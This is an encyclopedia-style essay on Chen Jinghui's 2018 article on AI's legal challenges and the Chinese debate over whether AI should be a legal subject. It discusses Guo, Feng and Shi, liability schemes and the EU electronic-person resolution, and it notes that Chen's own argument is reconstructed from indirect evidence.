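# Chen Jinghui's 2018 article on where AI's legal challenges should begin

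## The Chinese debate on AI and law in 2017 and 2018

"The legal challenges of artificial intelligence: where should we begin?" (人工智能的法律挑战：应该从哪里开始？) is a 2018 article by the Chinese legal philosopher Chen Jinghui (陈景辉), published in that year's fifth issue of the journal *Comparative Law Studies* (比较法研究). Chen asks whether AI poses a new challenge to legal concepts, the basic categories that many rules share, such as subject, right, duty and liability. This question comes before the question of how to regulate AI's uses. For Chen, the answers about the other concepts depend on AI's own legal status.

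Chen works on the general theory of law at the law school of Renmin University of China. In a later article, *法律人思维与法律观点* ("Legal thinking and the legal point of view"), Chen (2024) asked whether lawyers have a distinctive way of thinking. Chen answered that they reason like everyone else but have to state the law's view of a matter instead of their own.

The 2018 article appeared about a year into a surge in Chinese legal writing on AI, most of which uses a few terms without questioning them.

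### Subjects, objects and companies

A legal subject (法律主体) can hold rights and owe duties, and legal personality (法律人格) is the standing that makes an entity a subject. A legal object is something that subjects own, use or protect. Feng Jie (2019), in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("Jurisprudential reflections on the legal-subject status of AI entities"), illustrates the difference between subject and object with a cat. The owner can claim compensation if someone injures the cat, and can give the cat to a friend. In both cases the legal relation is between the owner and other people, and the cat is its object.

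Biology does not determine who is a legal subject. Slaves were human beings, but slave-holding societies denied them legal personality. Drawing on the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen, Feng goes further and treats even the ordinary human being as a construction in law. On this view, "person" is shorthand for a bundle of rights and duties that concern the same human being, much as factoring out a common term in algebra avoids repeating it.

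A company is the standard example of a legal subject that is not human. It can buy land, rent offices and bring lawsuits, although it has no mind or hands. Lawyers handle this through attribution (归入). The founders adopt a charter that sets out who may do what for the company. When a director signs a lease as the charter prescribes, the law treats the signature as the company's act, just as it treats a guardian's act as the act of a ward who lacks legal capacity. Similarly, when the law imposes a duty on the company, the charter determines which human being must perform it, and if nobody does, payment comes from the company's assets.

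Feng explains companies' separate legal personality partly by convenience, but puts more weight on the limits of liability. Separate personality keeps the company's assets apart from its investors' private ones, so an investor's personal creditors cannot seize the company's assets, and the company's own creditors have first claim on them. Investors cannot withdraw their money when the business runs into difficulty, which makes the company's promises more credible to outsiders. They also normally lose no more than they invested. The company's own liability is limited too, because it can pay damages but cannot serve a prison sentence. Under articles 30 and 31 of China's Criminal Law, courts therefore fine the organisation and punish the people directly responsible.

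The company matters here because so many people compare machines to it when they argue about them. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, observed that arguments for AI personality typically rest on its practical usefulness and on a comparison with corporations. In China, Shi Guanbin (2019) also drew this comparison in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On AI's qualification as a civil subject"), suggesting that compulsory insurance money could back an AI system as registered capital backs a company.

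### Doctrine, and two meanings of "strong AI"

Most of the scholars in the debate specialized in a particular branch of law, such as criminal law or copyright. Lei Lei recounts in *法理论* ("Legal theory") that these branches have turned increasingly to doctrinal scholarship (法教义学) over about twenty years. Doctrinal scholars interpret existing law, order it as a system, and use that system to resolve new cases. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, a doctrinal scholar first asks whether the car is a defective product under existing rules and whether a person breached a duty of care. The scholar considers new legislation only if no sound reading of those rules gives an answer.

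Liu Yanhong (2019), who cites Chen's article in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI legal research"), compares doctrine to a set of formulas, because once scholars have settled how the concepts relate, nobody has to reason through each case from the beginning. Liu contrasts this systematic work with research on one problem at a time, and holds that a branch of law needs both.

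Lei complains that the doctrinal turn has left specialists in different branches of law barely able to follow one another's terms and disputes. Civil lawyers argue over the distinction between acts that create an obligation and acts that dispose of a right, while criminal lawyers argue over whether wrongness lies in the conduct or in its result. Lei proposes more work in legal theory, which studies basic legal concepts across the branches. Chen's question belongs to legal theory. A copyright lawyer writing about machine-made poems and a tort lawyer writing about robot accidents each have a doctrine to work with, but the concept of a legal subject belongs to neither field alone.

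"Weak" and "strong" AI are harder to define, because authors use the terms differently. Guo Shaofei's 2018 article *“电子人”法律主体论* ("On the electronic person as a legal subject") takes them from the American philosopher John Searle. In Guo's usage, weak AI is a tool that assists research, and strong AI is a suitably programmed computer that is equal to a human mind. Feng distinguishes them by where the rules come from. In weak AI, programmers write the rules beforehand, as they did for the older expert systems. Strong AI works out its own rules from examples, by deep learning among other methods, and may go beyond what its programmers specified.

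Nothing in use in 2018 was strong AI by Searle's definition. Feng's is much broader, so a program that had learned from samples to recognise new ones already had one of the marks of strong AI, and Feng wrote that strong AI was beginning to appear. Two scholars could therefore agree that only strong AI raises the question of personality and still disagree about whether the question was urgent. Guo thinks the question already arises with weak AI, because it shows enough autonomy to differ from a traditional machine, which is purely an object.

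Guo and Feng both add a third level, superintelligent AI, but leave it out of their legal analysis. Guo thinks it is too remote. Feng thinks that its arrival would overturn the moral and legal order and that mankind would begin to disappear gradually, so the present law of persons would not be the main concern.

### The State Council's plan

Chinese lawyers had events in AI to write about before they had a policy. The program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and a volume of poems by Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice came out in May 2017. The larger push came with the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, dated 8 July and published on 20 July.

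Most of the plan concerns research and industry. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030. It also wanted ethical norms and regulations in some fields by 2020, a first system of laws, norms and policies by 2025, and a more complete one by 2030. It asked researchers to study basic theoretical questions in the law and ethics of AI.

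The wording that legal scholars picked up is in the fifth part, among the supporting measures. There the State Council calls for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, and for a system of traceability and accountability. It then calls for work to 明确人工智能法律主体, together with the related rights, duties and liabilities.

That phrase could mean "clarify AI's status as a legal subject", which leaves open the possibility that a machine could be one. It could also mean "clarify who the legal subjects are where AI is concerned", that is, which developer, owner or user is responsible for it. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) does not settle the question because it omits the word "legal" and has "clarify the main body of AI". The neighbouring words are about accountability, which fits the second meaning at least as well as the first, and the State Council does not propose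 legal personality for machines anywhere in the plan.

Guo nevertheless read the phrase as a call to define AI as a subject, and proposed "electronic person" as the proper name. The plan's next sentence is a much more practical instruction for officials to concentrate on fields where applications are already fairly mature, such as self-driving and service robots, and to work out safety rules for them quickly. Chinese scholars could therefore find support in the same passage both for asking a general question about legal status and for regulating one product at a time, and the State Council did not rank the two.

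Liu reports that criminal-law writing on AI grew explosively from 2017, and suggests that the plan's policy signal was perhaps the reason. Zuo Weimin, in *热与冷* ("Hot and cold"), found that official and academic interest in legal AI was higher in China than in many other countries, while its practical results in the courts lagged behind. The question of AI's legal status also appeared in the press a year before Chen gave it a similar place, when a China Daily (2017) opinion piece of 21 November 2017 called AI's capacity to be a civil subject "the first major problem".

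### "Electronic persons" in Europe

The foreign precedent Chinese authors cited most readily came from the European Parliament. Its legal affairs committee published a draft report on civil-law rules for robots on 31 May 2016 and adopted it on 12 January 2017. The full Parliament passed it as a resolution on 16 February 2017.

As Guo paraphrases paragraph 59, Parliament asked that any assessment of future legislation consider all possible legal solutions. One was to create, in the long run, a specific legal status for robots, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones would be electronic persons responsible for making good the damage they cause. Electronic personality might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal with third parties independently. Parliament was only asking for this option to be studied. The resolution gave robots no legal status and did not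 bind the European Commission, to which Parliament addressed it.

Guo defines an electronic person (电子人) as a machine or system, built with electronic technology, that has features of human intelligence and acts autonomously. Unlike "robot", the term covers software without a mechanical body, but it leaves out the many robots with little or no intelligence. Guo also excludes cash machines and automatic share-trading systems, because they only follow fixed steps.

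Guo cited the resolution and three other cases to show that the idea had some basis in practice. In 2010, Japan entered Paro, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal, in a household register, with its inventor as father. In February 2016 the US road-safety regulator told Google that a self-driving system could count as the "driver" of a car under federal law. On 25 October 2017, Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia.

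These measures differ in scope. The American letter answered a question about how vehicle safety standards apply to self-driving cars. Calling software a "driver" for that purpose does not allow it to own property or defend a lawsuit. Only the Saudi announcement purported to give a machine a general status, and Guo does not say which rights came with it. Guo concedes that such measures were still rare worldwide and that some were only proposals.

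### Three camps

Feng sorted the Chinese positions on AI's legal status into three groups, with one author representing each. Yuan Zeng would grant AI limited legal personality. Wu Handong would refuse it, arguing that a robot is neither a living natural person nor, like a company, a collection of natural persons with an independent will of its own. Yi Jiming takes a position in between, arguing that AI is neither thing nor person because its capacity for thought takes it beyond the concept of a thing, while its role is still that of a tool that serves people. Feng sides with Wu's group and rejects Yi's position outright, on the ground that everything in law is either a subject or an object.

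All three articles appeared in the fifth issues of their journals in 2017. Yuan wrote about personality itself, Wu surveyed institutional arrangements for the age of AI, and Yi asked whether AI creations count as works under copyright law. Feng noticed that authors who set out to discuss a concrete legal problem also took a position on AI's status, to a greater or lesser degree.

The map shows the range of opinion but gives little indication of how many people held each view. Feng thought there was little systematic research on the question and, beyond the journal literature, could cite only a master's thesis and four papers from a January 2018 conference in Xi'an. But Feng does not cite Guo's article, which is entirely about AI's status and had appeared in 2018 in the same journal that published Feng.

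Guo instead divided the field into those who see AI as an object and those who see it as a subject, and counted limited personality as a version of the second view. In *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a qualified subject of criminal liability?"), Ye Liangfang also found two opposing sides in criminal law. They disagreed over whether an AI system should itself be held criminally liable for a "crime" that it commits independently, outside the scope of its programming. Ye pointed out that those who support liability assume that strong AI will one day exist.

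Shi, writing in 2019 when the dispute was still fierce, does not fit neatly into any of Feng's groups. Shi saw no obstacle in principle to making AI a civil subject and thought legislators could already design a workable scheme. But Shi saw no urgency, believing that existing law could still handle the problems AI had raised, and thought the eventual choice should depend on a judgement about what serves human interests.

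## Chen's argument about where to begin

Chen's article is about when scholars should ask whether AI should be a legal subject, the question on which the camps in the personality debate disagree.

Neither the full text of the article nor an abstract was available, so the evidence for its argument is indirect. Only three points are reliable: the question about concepts, the priority of status, and a passage on page 142 that Liu cites when writing that many supposed AI problems are not "challenges to law". The steps that connect these points below are a reconstruction of the most plausible version of the argument, and the examples are not Chen's.

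### What counts as a challenge to law

The passage that Liu cites suggests that Chen uses "challenge" in a strict sense. Any new technology creates work for lawyers, but most of that work leaves the law's basic categories unchanged. Reconstructing the strict sense requires distinguishing three cases. In the first, existing rules already cover the new facts. In the second, a rule is missing and legislators must add one. In the third, the categories that legislators would use to write the new rule no longer fit.

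One case can illustrate all of them. A driverless car hits a pedestrian at a crossing and breaks her leg. The owner was sitting in the back and had not touched the controls.

Suppose first that investigators find a faulty camera, which the manufacturer should have caught before the car left the factory. The manufacturer sold a defective product and pays for the harm. Although the facts are new, the same rule would apply to an exploding kettle. Liu thinks that much of the Chinese literature treats cases like this as deeper problems than they are, and gives the example of a worker's death at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, which became known as the first killing by a robot. The machine was running an automatic routine and could not think for itself, so Liu sees no essential difference between this death and other industrial accidents. Liu also criticizes papers that discuss theft from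 cash machines under the heading of AI. China's first cash machine went into service in 1987, and the legal debate over whether anyone can "deceive" a machine arose without AI.

Now suppose the camera worked and nobody can find a defect. The driving system had learned from examples and braked late for reasons its manufacturer could not have foreseen, and the owner had no clear duty to watch the road. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, which appeared in Chinese translation in 2024, describe how fault and causation become hard to prove when the producer can hardly foresee a flaw and the user's duty to supervise is vague. They then ask which liability rule would keep the costs of AI-related harm lowest.

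*人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应* ("The challenge of AI damage to traditional tort law and the legislative response") proposes one such rule. It would add the system's designer to the parties liable for a defective AI product, and make the designer liable without fault. It would also write ethical norms into the standard for a defect, and reverse the burden of proof for design defects so that the injured pedestrian would not have to explain how the software went wrong. These would be substantial changes, but legislators could make all of them using "product", "defect" and "liability" much as tort lawyers already do, without deciding anything new about who is able to act.

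A legal concept fails only in a stranger case. Suppose that the system set its own priorities, weighed the pedestrian's safety against its passenger's hurry and took the risk, and that everyone from the designer to the owner had done all that the law could reasonably require. A human driver who made that choice would be negligent, so a court would want to know whose act it was. If the car is merely a thing, nobody acted, and the broken leg is legally like an injury from a branch that falls in a storm. That seems wrong, because the system did weigh her safety and discount it. But if the choice was an act, the only candidate for having performed it is the system, which owes no legal duties. Only this version of the accident challenges a legal concept, namely the concept of who acted.

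A rough test for telling missing rules from failing concepts is whether the best statute legislators could write using today's legal vocabulary would cover the case. The test is imperfect. For example, a compulsory insurance fund could pay every pedestrian hit by a driverless car without anyone having to decide who acted. The gap in the concept would remain, but it would no longer matter much for compensation. It would still matter in criminal law, where somebody has to answer for the act itself even if the fund has paid the victim.

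Lawyers also don't have to abandon a concept as soon as it comes under strain. Khan and Jiliani (2023), in *Expanding the Boundaries of Jurisprudence in the Era of Technological Advancements*, list three possible responses when AI and big data put pressure on the law's foundational categories. Lawyers can reconsider whether a category deserves its independent status, reinterpret it, or defend it and try to understand it better. In the pedestrian's case, they might stop asking for an act and attach liability to the risk of running such a car. They might stretch "act" to include a system's choices. Or they might insist that some human decision lies behind every accident and keep looking for it, and if they find it, the concept was sound and the law only lacked a rule.

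Chinese authors often use "challenge" more loosely than Chen does. Wang Linkun (2025), in *人工智能技术对法律挑战的理论分析* ("A theoretical analysis of the legal challenges of AI technology"), identifies the challenge with several tensions, including one between rapid technical change and slow-moving law. Faster legislation would ease that tension without changing any legal concept.

Ma Changshan (2018), in *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal change in the age of the intelligent internet"), comes closer to Chen's question. Ma reports that existing rules no longer cover the facts properly, that the logic behind them explains less than it did, and that dispute resolution has run into obstacles. Ma infers from this a "legal revolution" that reaches legal values, the relation of rights to duties, and the concept of legal conduct. By the strict standard, gaps in coverage and obstructed procedures are not evidence of such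 a revolution. Ma would need to show, concept by concept, that the old category is inadequate.

A 2024 article, *数字法学真的来了吗?* ("Has digital law really arrived?"), applies a similar standard to a whole field. It concludes that "digital law" is not a genuine academic proposition, because scholars can explain its problems by refining existing legal theory.

### From concepts to status

Chen's most likely reason for examining concepts before rules is that legislators have to write rules in concepts. Legislators who place the user of a driverless car under a driver's duties, for example, assume that the car is an object, that using it is a kind of conduct, and that the user is the right subject to bear those duties. If any of these assumptions is unsound, the new statute has the same fault as the law it was meant to repair. If they are all sound, traffic and tort lawyers can draft the rules with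 little need for legal theory. On this reconstruction, scholars must find out whether such assumptions are sound before they can know what work to do.

This leads fairly directly to the case against piecemeal regulation. Lawyers who take up copyright, accidents and crime one at a time still answer the question of what AI is, but they do so in passing and for their own purposes, and their answers may be inconsistent. Liu, who opposes legal personality for AI, asks questions that illustrate this danger. If an AI system held the copyright in what it produced, could it sue a developer who took the work? Would the developer need the system's consent before altering its program? Could the developer still own the system? Deciding who is the author of a poem can therefore also mean revisiting property law and civil procedure.

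A list of separate problems also gives no reason to address one before another. A June 2026 essay in the journal *Twenty-First Century*, *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* ("AI legislation in China: from guarding against risk to seeking fit"), objects to AI legislation organised around a list of risks and traces many of those risks to a mismatch between 能 and 智, roughly capability and intelligence. Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("The fundamental issues of AI legislation"), also wants a theoretical basis before China adopts a unified AI law, and finds it in deep-learning algorithms and the relation between humans and machines. Wanting one underlying question therefore does not by itself lead to legal status, so Chen needs a separate argument for starting there.

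The objection to piecemeal work has less force against modest rules. Answers from different fields conflict only if each is about AI in general, and many are not. The American letter that let software count as a "driver" did not require any change to property law. Such local meanings can coexist in law. Chen's order of questions is more useful for guarding against a local answer with general consequences, such as giving a machine the right to own things.

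The natural argument for putting status before the other concepts is that the others all involve a subject. A right belongs to someone, a duty binds someone, and liability falls on someone. Changing who can be a subject therefore affects all of these concepts at once, whereas changing what counts as a copyright "work" leaves most of them alone. While the driverless car is an object, a court looks for a defendant among the manufacturer, the programmer, the owner and perhaps the passenger. If the car were a subject, it could be a defendant too, and the court would have to decide what duties it owed, what assets it could pay from, and whether it could bring its own claim against a careless pedestrian.

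The proposal to make designers liable without fault follows this order. It starts from the nature of AI, moves to the finding that AI lacks the elements of a civil subject and is still a product, and only then turns to reforming product liability. The finding on status narrows the task because it rules out the machine as a defendant. But it does not prove that the order was necessary, since someone who simply assumed that cars are products could have proposed the same reforms.

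The argument also works only if lawyers can settle an entity's status before they settle its particular rights and duties. Kelsen treats "person" as shorthand for a bundle of rights and duties. If he is right, lawyers can't settle an entity's status until they know which rights and duties are in the bundle.

It is unclear from the evidence whether Chen would make AI a legal subject. Liu rejects AI personality but cites Chen only on what counts as a challenge to law, and a scholar who puts the question of status first can answer it either way. If AI cannot be a legal subject, many of its legal problems are new facts or missing rules, and specialists in each branch of law can handle them. If it can, someone must first work out what kind of subject it is.

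### A parallel in Chen's work on codification

Chen makes a similar argument about a subject unrelated to technology. *法典化与法体系的内部构成* ("Codification and the internal structure of the legal system") discusses the enthusiasm for new codes that followed China's Civil Code, when lawyers in almost every branch of law wanted a code of their own. They took the Civil Code as their model, defined a code as a systematic body of law that begins with a general part, and believed that their own branches would easily meet this definition.

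Chen replies that the formula describes the result of codification, not the theory behind it. In Chen's view, a code is ultimately justified because the branch of law it covers is complete in its values. Only some branches are, so others cannot have a code, however carefully their specialists draft the general part.

In that dispute the prior question clearly deserves to come first, because the answer can end the project. In the 2018 article Chen again looks for what a popular programme takes for granted, but the same reasoning only partly applies. Much AI regulation would be needed whether or not AI can be a legal subject. If it cannot, proposals for electronic personality fail, but a driverless car would still need brakes, safety tests and insurance.

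### Whether the more basic question should come first

One question is more basic than another if the answer to the second depends on the answer to the first. This logical dependence does not settle the order in which people should work on them. People did arithmetic for thousands of years before logicians tried to define a number. Merchants formed companies, and courts heard claims against them, while jurists were still arguing about what a company was.

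Two Chinese authors illustrate the difference between what is basic and what comes first. Yang Mohan (2024), in *人工智能法律关系挑战与制度调整* ("AI's challenge to legal relations and institutional adjustment"), holds that AI changes the elements of a legal relation. In Yang's account, the subjects of the law and their conduct become "intelligent", which complicates how people exercise rights, perform duties and bear liability, and the objects of rights also change. Although this diagnosis is conceptual, Yang draws on a wave of local legislation in the United States to recommend that China pass scattered AI rules first and a dedicated AI statute later. Shi sees no urgency in granting AI civil status, but still wants scholars to do more research on the question so that future legislators can draw on it.

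Chen can accept much of this, since the thesis is about where scholarship should begin, and legislators may have reasons to act sooner. The harder objection, which applies to scholars too, is that problems with a concept often show up only in particular cases. Someone thinking about "act" in the abstract would have had little reason to doubt the concept. The doubt raised above came from changing the details of one accident until the usual answers no longer worked, which took some knowledge of product liability and negligence. A theorist who starts with the concept may defend it against difficulties that never occur and overlook real ones. Liu adds the practical worry that lawyers need to gather more real-life examples before they regulate AI, and that theories fit only for a remote future waste resources.

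Chen's best reply is that "begin" refers to the question a scholar brings to a case, so scholars can still use cases. The accident supplies evidence, but a scholar has to know what it might be evidence of. Someone who looks only for a workable rule will find one, perhaps the insurance fund, and may never notice that it doesn't settle who acted. Chen could add that the first step already uses the concept. A lawyer who begins with product liability treats the car as an object by calling it a defective product, and so takes a position on its status without arguing for it.

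This reply is sound, but it makes the thesis more modest. Lawyers rely on unargued assumptions all the time, and they need to defend one only when there is reason to doubt it. The faulty camera gives them no such reason. A sensible lawyer would proceed as doctrinal scholars do and examine the concept of an act only if old and new rules both failed, which is nearly the reverse of the order Chen recommends.

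Chen's order is more convincing where a mistake would be hard to undo. If a court compensates the pedestrian under a makeshift rule, legislators can replace the rule the following year. Making the car a legal person would be harder to reverse, because the car might by then have property, contracts and creditors, and legislators would have to decide what happens to all of them.

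## Whether AI's legal status must be settled first

Like Chen, Guo, an associate professor at Henan Normal University, traces AI's legal problems to the question of status. Guo's article appeared a few months before Chen's, in the third 2018 issue of *Oriental Law* (东方法学). Guo holds that copyright in machine-made works, liability for harm, and the validity of contracts that AI enters into all depend on whether AI is a subject or an object, and expects different answers to produce different institutions, legislation and legal effects.

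Guo wrote before Chen's article appeared, and neither Feng nor Shi cites it, so none of them was answering Chen. Their work can still be used to test the claim that AI's legal status must be settled first. If the claim is right, a scholar should be able to decide AI's status without already having a view on how contracts or compensation ought to work.

### Guo's arguments from history and capacity

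One of Guo's arguments is that the class of legal subjects has room for electronic persons because it has at various times included animals and lifeless things. This history answers the objection that only human beings can be legal subjects, but it is not a reason to add machines. Slaves gained legal personality because they were human beings whom the law had wronged, and companies because it was useful in business, so robots would need a reason of their own. Recent precedents don't provide one. Saudi Arabia made the robot Sophia a citizen, but Shi reports that its apparent intelligence in interviews came from its developers' planning.

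Guo's argument from capacity is more ambitious. Guo holds that the status of existing legal subjects rests on a certain kind of being, capacity and morality, and that electronic persons have all three. In Guo's view, an ordinary adult can judge a machine's capacity from its behaviour, which matters much more than how its mind arises or whether it knows that it is conscious. A driverless car that adjusts its speed, waits at red lights and avoids pedestrians shows perception, judgement and decision, as a human driver does. Guo counts even the moral priorities in the car's algorithm as its own, and concludes that the car should answer for its choices unless some of the responsibility belongs to its developers.

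Guo concedes that today's machines have only weak self-awareness, and that their responsibility will stay unclear until lawmakers settle what property they can hold and the basis for their liability. An electronic person with no assets cannot pay anyone, so lawmakers would have to settle part of liability law before the new status had much practical effect.

### The care robot's shopping order

Guo's third argument is that electronic personality would lower the costs of doing business. A care robot detects that household supplies are running short and orders replacements on its own initiative. The replacements are high-quality but expensive, and the person in its care thinks they are poor value.

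Guo reasons that if the robot is an object, the patient is entirely responsible for the purchase and has to pay for it. Patients who fear such bills trust their robots less and spend more time gathering information, making decisions and supervising. If the robot is an electronic person, it can act as the patient's agent, and the law of agency governs the order. Guo expects this to cut costs considerably. Some orders would depart so far from the patient's real wishes that the contract would be void or voidable, but Guo thinks the savings would far exceed the cost of those cases.

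The example depends on what agency law would do, and Guo does not work this out. Suppose the order costs 900 yuan and the patient would have spent 400. An agent who acts within its authority binds the principal, even to a bad bargain. If the patient set no spending limit when telling the robot to keep the cupboards full, the patient owes 900 yuan whether the robot is a tool or an agent.

Legal personality makes a difference only if the robot exceeded its authority, say by spending more than a 500-yuan limit. Even then, the patient may have to pay if the seller had good reason to believe the robot was allowed to spend more. Otherwise, the seller can seek payment from the robot, which is worth doing only if the robot has money.

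Lawmakers could also protect the patient without creating a new kind of person. Takashi Izumo (2019), in *A Study on Digital Specific Property (Digital Peculium)*, takes up an idea of the Italian jurist Ugo Pagallo and compares robots' owners with the masters of Roman slaves. Under this rule, which gives the robot no legal status, the owner sets aside a fixed sum for the robot and is liable for at most that sum. With 600 yuan set aside, the patient would risk only that amount. Izumo expects the rule to bring certainty to automatic purchases of daily goods and to the running of automated warehouses.

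The American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 offers another model. It recognises "electronic agents", programs that can act in a transaction without anyone reviewing each step. Guo points out that these programs are only tools for carrying out transactions, not agents in the ordinary legal sense, but the distinction may not matter to a seller who wants payment.

Calling the robot an object therefore does not settle how much the patient owes. Guo also bases the robot's status on contract law, arguing that it should be a legal person because the rules for its purchases would then work better. If a spending cap would work as well, this is no longer a reason to make the robot a legal person.

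### Feng's two conditions

Feng argues that an entity must meet two conditions to be a person in law, so capable behaviour is not enough. The factual condition is a will that can handle rights and duties. Holders of a right must know they have it and be able to choose whether to use it. Those who owe a duty must know it exists, foresee what follows from a breach and adjust their conduct. The normative condition is that the law should grant the entity standing, which is a matter of legal policy. Slaves, for example, met the factual condition but not the normative one.

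The will that Feng has in mind must grasp norms as well as facts. When someone signs a name, the hand moves in much the same way whether the signature concludes a marriage, transfers property or vouches for a statement, but its meaning under rules differs. Feng argues that even chimpanzees, which recognise themselves in mirrors and grieve for dead relatives, do not grasp norms. A chimpanzee that eats a banana from its keeper and gets a pat on the head learns that it can do so again. If the keeper hits it for snatching another's banana, it learns that it can't do that. These experiences teach the chimpanzee what happens when it acts in a certain way, without teaching it what it ought to do.

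Feng groups robots with chimpanzees. A robot can know about itself, choose a route to a goal and correct its course after a negative instruction, but on Feng's account it responds only to permission and punishment as facts. A system that assists judges can find earlier cases with similar features and report their outcomes, but Feng denies that it can understand why like cases should be treated alike.

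Guo's test may give too much weight to a machine's good behaviour, but Feng's requires something that behaviour may never reveal, and it is hard to see how a court would check for it. Some human drivers keep to the speed limit only because they fear a fine, and nobody doubts their legal personality. Feng could answer that these drivers can understand the rule even if they don't care about it. But the evidence for that is mostly what they say and do, and machines increasingly say and do the same things.

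Shi also observes that legal systems everywhere treat people without legal capacity, such as infants, as civil subjects, although they may show little of the mental life that opponents of AI personality demand. Feng can reply that a guardian acts for the child, much as directors act for a company. Robots, in Feng's view, have no such representative. A company consists of human beings and acts through them, whereas a robot is made by human beings, and its acts are attributed to them. This describes the present law accurately, but lawmakers could appoint a representative for a robot. A 2024 article, *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* ("Rethinking the establishment of AI's legal-subject status"), proposes roughly this, giving AI limited civil capacity, like that of some human wards, and applying the rules of guardianship to its dealings with others.

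Feng's case therefore rests mainly on the normative condition, which requires a good reason to give robots standing. Companies meet this condition because separate liability serves the people behind them. Animals do not, because if a pet were a legal person, its owner could set aside a small sum as the pet's own property and refuse to pay a bitten passer-by anything more. Feng sees the same danger with robots, and no benefit in making them apologise or go to prison. A robot might learn to avoid the conduct that led to a sanction, but it would not come to think it had done wrong.

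### Three ways of paying the victim

Robots start out with no property, so someone else has to provide the money when they cause harm. Feng describes three ways of doing this.

The simplest approach is to make the robot's owner pay, or its producer if the design was faulty, its user if the user mishandled it, or several of them together. They pay from their own property, and the law treats the robot as their tool.

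Alternatively, these people could separately or jointly set up a compensation fund, and victims could claim up to its limit. If a driverless car causes a loss of a million yuan and the fund pays at most 600,000, the victim bears the remaining 400,000. Feng thinks society might tolerate this partial release from liability to help the robot industry grow. The fund would be a legal person, so the robot would not need to be one.

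The last scheme is compulsory insurance, which the producer or owner would buy, as with cover for motor vehicles or pets. It spreads the cost across society. Lawmakers could combine it with the fund, which would then cover losses the insurance left out, such as the missing 400,000 yuan. Feng leaves the choice to legislative policy and insists that human beings bear the cost in every case. However, Feng would keep the people or companies behind a robot responsible unless the robot itself could profit from its operation, and does not say what should happen if it could.

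None of these schemes requires AI to have legal personality. Yet Feng says AI's legal status is the theoretical question to resolve before any concrete legal measures, because it directly affects whether the robot or someone else is liable. The two positions are compatible, since ruling out the robot as a defendant leaves open how people should pay.

Feng treats legal status as the prior question but relies partly on the law of liability to answer it, which is a difficulty for the threshold claim. Feng decides that robots should not have standing partly because the three schemes compensate victims without it. If all three had failed and victims regularly went unpaid, the argument against personality would be weaker.

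Lawmakers could also adopt compulsory insurance without deciding whether robots are legal persons. Feng uses it to show that robots can remain objects, while Shi would use it to give a robot with legal personhood its first assets. An injured pedestrian claiming within the policy's limit might notice no difference. Lawmakers can therefore settle much of how victims are compensated before they settle AI's legal status.

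### Possible but not urgent

Shi asks separately whether AI could be a civil subject and whether it needs to be, questions that Guo and Feng tend to argue together. On the first question, Shi answers the objection that giving machines legal personality would degrade human beings. Shi replies that companies also have legal personality and remain instruments of the people who profit from them. In Shi's view, a robot would have limited personality and be both a subject and an object. Its owner would hold whatever it earned and could dispose of it.

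Shi proposes that when such a robot causes harm, the victim would be paid from its insurance first and then from its earnings, to protect the investor. After a payout, the owner could insure the robot again. If insurers refused, the robot would have to withdraw from civil activity, and an owner who let it continue uninsured would be jointly liable for any harm that followed. Feng, who allows no status between subject and object and holds that only the number of a subject's rights and duties can vary, would reject this mixture. But the robot's legal label might make little difference under Shi's scheme, because the owner controls the robot's property and risks full liability for letting it operate uninsured, much as the owner of a dangerous tool might.

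Shi finds other solutions to the problems that are supposed to require legal personality for AI. For copyright, a court can treat the machine's output as the work of the person who used it. For self-driving cars, Shi knows of no scholar who would solve the liability problem by making the car a legal person. The proposals concern the liability of the driver and the manufacturer. Under one of them, the driver pays for an accident after ignoring the car's request to take over, and the manufacturer pays if the car should have made that request but didn't. Because of these alternatives, Shi sees no urgency in deciding whether to grant AI personality and leaves that choice to a later judgement about human interests.

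Shi's approach reverses the threshold claim by having lawyers first try to solve copyright and liability problems with existing tools, and turn to AI's legal status if those tools are not enough. The approach has its own weakness, because "human interests" include those of both manufacturers who want a cap on liability and pedestrians who want full payment, and Shi gives no rule for choosing between them.

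*论机器人的法律人格* ("On the legal personality of robots", 2018) departs from the threshold claim in another way. It keeps AI as an object in principle but would treat it as a subject in particular situations, by a legal fiction, which is something the law treats as true for a given purpose although it is not. On this view, AI has no single status to settle first, because a care robot, for example, might count as an agent when it orders soap but as a product when it drops a patient.

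### The dispute in 2024 and 2025

Generative AI has revived the debate but has not brought much more agreement. Some writers still give AI's legal status the same priority as Chen does. *有限理性存在者* ("Beings of limited rationality", 2024) calls robots' status as rights-holders the core issue that most urgently needs clarifying, and proposes several levels of rights-holder.

The fullest recent case for giving AI legal personality by fiction is *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* ("AI's status as a subject by legal fiction, re-examined", 2024). It starts from a premise that Feng shares, that the law of persons serves human beings. Lawmakers create new subjects by analogy with the human being to protect human interests. The article argues that AI fits the analogy and that its personality would best serve efficiency and order. Lawmakers would have to set rules for creating and ending an AI subject, and provide for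 a human supervisor, property, liability, and measures to prevent and remedy harm. The article goes further than Shi in calling legal personality the only workable solution. That claim is too strong, because Feng's three schemes and Izumo's cap would all compensate victims without making AI a legal person.

Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025) reject this way of arguing in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* ("An ontological analysis of generative AI's qualification as a subject"). They object that both camps weigh usefulness and never ask what a subject is. They argue that this philosophical question must be answered before any practical decision about AI's status, which is the purest version of the view that status comes first.

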